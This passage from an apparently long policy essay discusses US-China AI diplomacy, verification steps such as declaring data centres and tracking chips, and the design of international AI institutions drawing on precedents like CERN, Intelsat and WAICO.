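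Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also wants both countries to work out specific cases in which an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing these cases down together would show whether the two leaders had agreed on anything, without exposing secrets.

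### How much further the two could go

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the United States and China may not be able to achieve much more than they did in September. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore does not want to give up its lead, and China does not want to make that lead permanent. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content for now if each government learned how the other sees the risks.

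American policy is consistent with this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and needed watching, but he opposes any global regulation of it.

People inside the AI industry have asked for more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called for slower development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November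 that people might not keep control of a far more capable AI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

Amodei's proposal is more practical than a treaty because its first part needs no foreign consent. Evaluators who work inside a company can see training runs that no satellite could detect. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators admitted by American companies, and American officials would trust evaluators at a Chinese company even less. For their work to count as verification between rivals, the evaluators would need to answer to both governments or to a third party both accept.

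A pause by American companies alone could last only about as long as their lead. If Chinese developers are four months behind, they would catch up in four months. A joint pause would avoid that problem, but it would also freeze the American lead. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, it was the follower that needed persuading. Similarly, China has for years refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons while its own arsenal is much smaller.

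Beijing's main objection is that Washington asks for cooperation while restricting China's chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in other countries. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule and that the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi had told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. China also links issues that Washington would rather keep separate. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

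This objection is partly a bargaining position, since China would want the chips even without a safety agreement. But the American offer does have a real gap. The United States wants China to accept staying behind, and so far it has offered only a telephone line in return. Allowing a fixed number of chip sales each year, in exchange for declarations of where the chips are, would give China a reason to be more open and would improve the American count. Many in Washington would oppose that trade after the smuggling of recent years.

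McGuire and Chan are probably right about the near future, because neither government has shown any wish to limit its own companies. But that could change quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months. If a serious AI accident made leaders want limits, they would need ways to check compliance that already worked, and those take years to develop.

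### Steps from easiest to hardest

Any serious negotiation would revive the 1946 quarrel over who goes first, but small steps make it easier to settle. Suppose a complete exchange of concessions is worth 60 to each side, but a state that takes the other's concessions and gives nothing gets 100. In a single exchange, a state does better by cheating. If the two sides divide the exchange into rounds worth 6 each, a state that cheats gets 10 once and loses every later round. Keeping the bargain is then worth more if each side sees more than a 40% chance of another round, because 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10. The arrangement should have no fixed last round, since both sides would expect cheating in that round and so have less reason to cooperate in the one before.

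| Step | What it requires | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Define an incident, staff the channel at both ends and test it every week | A few officials and a page of text | A government learns of a serious incident from the press, or a test call goes unanswered for a day |
| Publish the military understanding in identical words | Agreement on what "major" and "involved" mean | A year passes without a text, or the two versions differ on these words |
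| Exchange tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking | Experts who can meet without revealing how to build a weapon | One side sends only what it has already published |
| Declare large data centres and large training runs | A threshold that both revise every year | Satellites find a large site that nobody declared |
| Let inspectors sample one data centre in each country | Sealed equipment that both sides trust | The host keeps postponing visits, or an inspector passes secrets to the armed forces |
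| Cap training or slow it together | A reliable count of chips, and devices that resist tampering | Chips disappear from the count, or a model appears that no declared run could have produced |

The first two steps could begin immediately, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. These steps would require so little that failing to take them would be strong evidence against the rest. The third is harder than it looks, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen also lists the difficult parts of making one.

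The declarations need no new technology and would give inspectors something to check, so they are the most useful step that neither government has discussed in public. The last step cannot start until engineers have built the devices, but the growth of AI would then help spread them. If the world's computing power kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year and every new chip carried a trusted device from 2028, chips without one would make up about 9% of the total by 2030 (1/3.3²). That 9% would still equal all the computing power that existed in 2028, so inspectors would have to find the old chips too.

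## Choosing an institution and its members

Talks between the United States and China don't give the other 190 or so governments a share of AI's gains or a say in how it develops. To get these, they would need an institution with members, votes and money. Governments have built several such institutions since 1945 to pool a technology, but these differ greatly in what they gave their members and how much they contributed to peace.

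### Five bodies that pooled a technology

| Body | Members | Votes | Money | What members shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952–2002 | France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg at first | An independent High Authority of nine people decided by majority, on some matters with ministers' consent | A levy of up to 1% on coal and steel output | One market under common rules | Free trade in both goods, and the first stage of the European Union |
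| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, since 1954 | 12 states at first, now 25 | One per state | Roughly $1.5 billion a year, in proportion to national income | Accelerators and published results | The discovery of the Higgs boson, and the World Wide Web |
| Intelsat, a satellite network, 1964–2001 | Mostly Western states at first, over 140 at the end | By investment, which came to follow use | In the same shares as the votes | Satellites | Telephone and television links across the oceans |
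| International Space Station, since 1998 | 15 governments, through five space agencies | Consensus, with the US agency NASA in the lead | Over $100 billion; each partner pays for its own part and barters for the rest | Crew time, power and transport | People aboard without a break since November 2000 |
| COVAX, a joint scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–2023 | About 190 countries and territories | Most members had none; the vaccine alliance Gavi and its partners decided | Over $12 billion, mostly from donors | Vaccine doses | About 0.9 billion doses by the end of 2021, against a target of 2 billion |

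### Whether the institution caused the peace

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the Coal and Steel Community in May 1950. Armies then depended on coal and steel, and he promised that pooling the two would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six states signed the treaty in April 1951.

The treaty did not literally achieve that, because each country's mills stayed on its own soil under their old owners, and a government bent on war could have ordered them to make guns. But the Community eased a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. France expected West Germany to outgrow it again and had been trying to restrain German industry, a policy the Americans would not support for long. Under the treaty Germany could recover, but an authority with French members could inspect German companies' books, fine them and break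 up their cartels. France accepted the same rules, so Germans did not have to see them as a punishment.

Other things were already keeping the peace when six governments founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. West Germany had no army, and American, British and French troops were on its soil. The United States had promised in 1949 to defend western Europe, and all six governments feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. The historian Alan Milward argued that they joined mainly for national reasons, such as France's need for German coal. The Community's executive, the High Authority, also turned out to be weak. When cheap oil left the mines with huge unsold stocks in 1959, the High Authority asked the governments' ministers for emergency powers over production, and they refused.

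So the Community probably didn't prevent a war in the 1950s. It helped later, as its members extended joint rule-making to the rest of their economies and gained a way to settle disputes that didn't depend on American troops. The United States and China lack the conditions that made this possible. They have no common enemy, unless they come to see uncontrolled AI as one, and no stronger state protects either from the other.

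The countries that founded CERN were already at peace and on good terms, and its convention rules out military work. It kept some Soviet and Western physicists in touch during the Cold War, but it did nothing to slow the arms race, and its members ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Sharing is also easier at CERN than it would be in AI, because discoveries in particle physics can't be sold.

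Intelsat is the closest precedent for a country sharing a technology in which it was far ahead. The American company Comsat began with 61% of the votes and managed the system, but it needed partners with another 12.5% to make major decisions. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the network and capped any country's vote at 40%. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

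The United States had a practical reason to share, because a satellite call needs a ground station at both ends. An AI model in Virginia can run without a foreign partner, although its owner depends on foreign factories for chips. The Soviet Union regarded Intelsat as an American body and founded a rival, Intersputnik, with eight allies in 1971. Neither network had much influence on the Cold War.

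Cooperation on the Space Station did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, but it continued afterwards because the partners depend on each other. Russian engines do much to keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its power. Russia joined in 1993, after the Cold War had ended, partly because Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. China was never a partner. A US law of 2011 bars NASA from most cooperation with China, which has since built its own station.

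COVAX, the international pool for buying Covid-19 vaccines, struggled to get early doses partly because its members could also buy elsewhere. Rich countries joined but also ordered directly from manufacturers, and took most of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on a factory in India, and the Indian government held back exports from March 2021 to vaccinate its own people. By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered 45% of its target, and only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. It had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed, two years after its deadline. A pool of AI chips would face the same difficulty unless it had a first claim on supply before a crisis began.

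### Proposals for AI

"CERN for AI" means different things to different people. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project to build the most advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory that partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland could join. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

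William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed that the United States and a group of allies build the most advanced AI together, in a project modeled on Intelsat. The United States would hold a small majority of the votes. Others favor an inspection agency over a joint laboratory, and OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would refuse AI products from countries that failed.

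Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also act without the two leading powers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for such coalitions in January 2026, partly to avoid having to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

| Proposal | Who would give up what | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage's single project | AI companies, their separate frontier projects; the US and China, national control | Any leading company or government |
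| Centre for Future Generations | European governments, money and some national projects | Only the governments that would pay |
| Forethought's Intelsat-style project | The US, sole control; allies, the right to build rival frontier models | The US, or the allies that supply the chip industry |
| Inspection agency | Leading states and companies, much of their secrecy | The US or China |
| Middle-power coalition | Members, their national champions and perhaps some American goodwill | No outsider, though Washington could put pressure on members |

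Brundage's project would end the race if every frontier developer joined, but it would become another competitor if one major developer stayed out. To join, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand their most valuable work to a body that others controlled. Whoever controlled a project that included every developer would have no rival, so its voting rules would matter far more than CERN's.

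The Centre's version requires nothing from the United States or China, so it could start soonest. It would cost about €11 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's budget but only about 1% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure. That budget could pay for good models for European hospitals and ministries, but it would not give Europe a lead in AI.

Forethought's plan is the only one designed around what the leader might accept, and it would give allies votes that Washington could not take back by changing an export rule. Its main danger is that China would see the United States and its allies pooling resources to build a decisive technology without it. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, this would give China a reason to sabotage the project. Offering China membership on published terms would reduce the danger, though probably not by much.

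An inspection agency would do more to keep the peace than to share the benefits of AI. Zambia, for example, might get a vote on the rules but no chips or models. The agency would also need the consent of the two states with the most to inspect, and neither is ready to give it.

The middle powers have more leverage than their computing power alone would give them. Countries outside the United States and China together hold about 18% of the world's AI compute, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. A coalition could trade continued supply for guaranteed access to models. But most of these countries rely on American troops, and South Korea, for example, seems unlikely to threaten the United States over access to AI. They could more realistically buy together and share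 open models.

### What WAICO can do

China has moved faster than the designers of these plans. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa among the signatories, along with China and Russia. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country joined. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 states had signed, and together they had more than a third of the world's people.

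WAICO's known powers are limited. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Kazakhstan's government says WAICO's purposes are exclusively civilian, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds joint research and education, and help in aligning national strategies. None of these sources mentions binding rules, inspections, voting rules or a budget, so members seem to have given up very little.

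Ratification has begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). Russia's government accepted it later that month (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. Signing commits a state to little, so the number of states that ratify and pay will be a better measure of support.

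The most concrete promises come from China itself. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) lists 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. That is 1,000 training places a year, or seven or eight for each of some 130 developing countries, which could staff a small government office but not build an industry. The warning system may do more good, since a day's notice of a cyclone saves lives even in a country with no AI engineers.

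A body with little authority can still have influence through standards. Suppose 30 health ministries adopt a common format for patient records that Chinese models can read but American models can't without costly changes. Most of the ministries would buy Chinese models, even though no rule required them to.

### Poorer states' needs or a rival bloc

Supporters say WAICO offers poorer states what other bodies neglect. In *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, Xiong (2026) argues that the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the OECD group of mostly rich countries, focuses more on the risks of frontier systems, while WAICO's members first need the means to build or run any system. A June study cited in aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* offers some independent support. It compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones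 made development its central concern.

Xiong also cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants cooperation to build local abilities and warns against exporting closed platforms that lock a country into one supplier. This is a good test of cooperation, and Chinese companies could fail it as easily as American ones.

Others see WAICO as a geopolitical project. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* calls it China's clearest attempt to build a parallel structure outside Western influence, and Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes it as a counterweight to the American-led Pax Silica. Among its members, Kazakhstan wants to narrow its technological gap, while a Russian deputy prime minister hopes membership will help sell Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере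 ИИ*.

WAICO's membership doesn't yet look like a closed bloc. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the European Union as members of the Partnership, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both the Partnership and WAICO. Kenya helped found WAICO and is also in the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony.

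Washington could push these countries into separate camps. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington was drafting a letter in August telling 35 countries they could not belong to both. A country forced to choose could take American chips and models, which Washington had cut off without warning in June, or Chinese models, which anyone can download, with fewer chips to run them on. Some would choose Beijing, turning a loose development club into the bloc that Washington feared.

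For now, WAICO meets a real need with modest means, and China, which leads it, also benefits. Its main weakness as a source of power for poorer states is that China has nearly all the advanced AI in the organisation. Even if every member had one vote, the other members' votes could not determine how Chinese chips are used. China's doctrine of "digital sovereignty", which Stanciuc sees as the basis of the organisation, also makes it unlikely that WAICO would object if a member used AI to watch its own citizens.

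### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies include nearly every state but have even less power. The UN General Assembly established both in August 2025 through its resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss such findings. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

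The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States cast one of the two votes against. It is home to most frontier developers and could withhold the information the panel most needs.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN must lead on AI governance and want the Dialogue to result in action. The resolution makes that difficult because the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs rather than a decision. So far the two bodies have been able to produce only reports and discussion, and no government has had to change a policy as a result.

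A shared set of facts is still worth having. The UN's climate panel gave governments a common body of science to negotiate from, even though it did not cut emissions itself. An AI panel that reports once a year will struggle to do the same, because AI changes so much between reports. The UN bodies and WAICO also exclude military AI, so they would not help a state worried about autonomous drones or a sudden attack.

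### Open or selective membership

A new institution's founders should settle membership first, because it affects everything else. An open body is fair, but it can do only what its most reluctant members allow. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that states cooperate more deeply when the keenest begin and admit others later. The European Coal and Steel Community grew this way, from six members into today's European Union of 27.

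But states left outside tend to build their own version, as the Soviet Union did with Intersputnik and China with its space station. The best compromise depends on the body's purpose. A body that provides training, medical models or computing time loses little by admitting everyone, while one that handles dangerous models has to be selective. It can still publish its entry conditions and apply them equally to rivals and friends.

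### Votes by state or by contribution

If each state has one vote, the countries that own the technology will keep it out of the institution. If votes are proportional to contributions, the largest owner decides everything. Here is how the votes would divide if contributions matched current shares of AI compute.

| Rule | US | China | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
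| By compute | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| By compute, with no state above 40% | 40% | 21% | 39% |

The last row applies Intelsat's cap and redistributes the surplus votes in proportion. If a simple majority decides, any two of the three groups can outvote the third. If decisions need two-thirds, the United States can block anything, and so can the other states if they vote together, but China can't, and it would not accept that. The founders could require two-thirds for admitting members and spending money, and give the United States and China each a veto over inspections on its own soil.

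Votes could also depend on each country's use of AI, as in Intelsat's permanent agreement. The United States accounts for about a fifth of the use of Claude, far below its share of compute. Washington would not accept votes based on use at first, but it might accept a rule that moved votes from compute to use over ten years, since it gave up control of Intelsat in about that time.

### Control of models or only of benefits

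States can agree to share the benefits of AI much more easily than they can agree to share control of it, but an institution that shared only the benefits would not reassure a rival or stop the provider from cutting off supply.

Shared control is technically possible without giving any member a complete copy of a model. The members could encrypt the model and split the key among five governments so that any three together can unlock it. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of refusing to cooperate in a crisis. If one government holds the model, the others have a 10% chance of losing access. With the split key, they lose access only if at least three refuse, and the chance of that is about 0.9% if the five decide independently. The split key also guards against misuse, since three governments would have to agree to it.

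Allies seldom decide independently of one another, and the government hosting the data centre could seize the machines while the model was running. The members would therefore need copies in several countries, which increases the risk of theft. Split keys make sense for a model that several states already want to build together, but they won't persuade a leading state to hand over a model it already has.

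### Exit rules

The Coal and Steel treaty ran for 50 years and had no exit clause. CERN allows members to leave, and Spain did so in 1969 over the cost before returning in 1983. Any Space Station partner can leave with a year's notice, but its modules would be of little use on their own.

The danger in AI is that a state joins the institution, learns how to build the most advanced models and leaves. If it keeps a copy of the newest model, it starts level with its former partners. The rules can't take away what its engineers have learned, but a state that loses access on the day it gives notice will probably fall behind quickly. The rules should therefore end access at once and also return the leaver's money, so that a member with an honest grievance doesn't lose everything.

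The other members also need protection in case the strongest one leaves. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying its dues in 2011. An AI body whose chips were all in one country could lose all its computing power at once if that country left.

### How capture or irrelevance would show

If one member had captured an institution, the signs would appear in its contracts and votes before they appeared in its speeches. A member probably controls the institution if it pays more than half the budget, supplies the head and most of the senior staff, and its companies win a much larger share of contracts than their products would earn in open competition. Stronger evidence would be several years without a decision that the largest contributor opposed. In WAICO's case, members should check whether it will fund a project that runs on American or European models,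 and whether its standards work as well with those models as with Chinese ones.

Members' behavior is better evidence of whether an institution matters than its activity, since even an irrelevant body can hold summits, issue declarations and add members every year. Members of an irrelevant body fall behind on their dues, send junior officials, and buy the same models on the same terms as countries that never joined. An early check will be possible in July 2027, by which time about 1,000 people should have taken up places under China's training pledge. If a frontier developer released a dangerous model and none of its customers' governments thought of calling the institution, that would prove the institution irrelevant.
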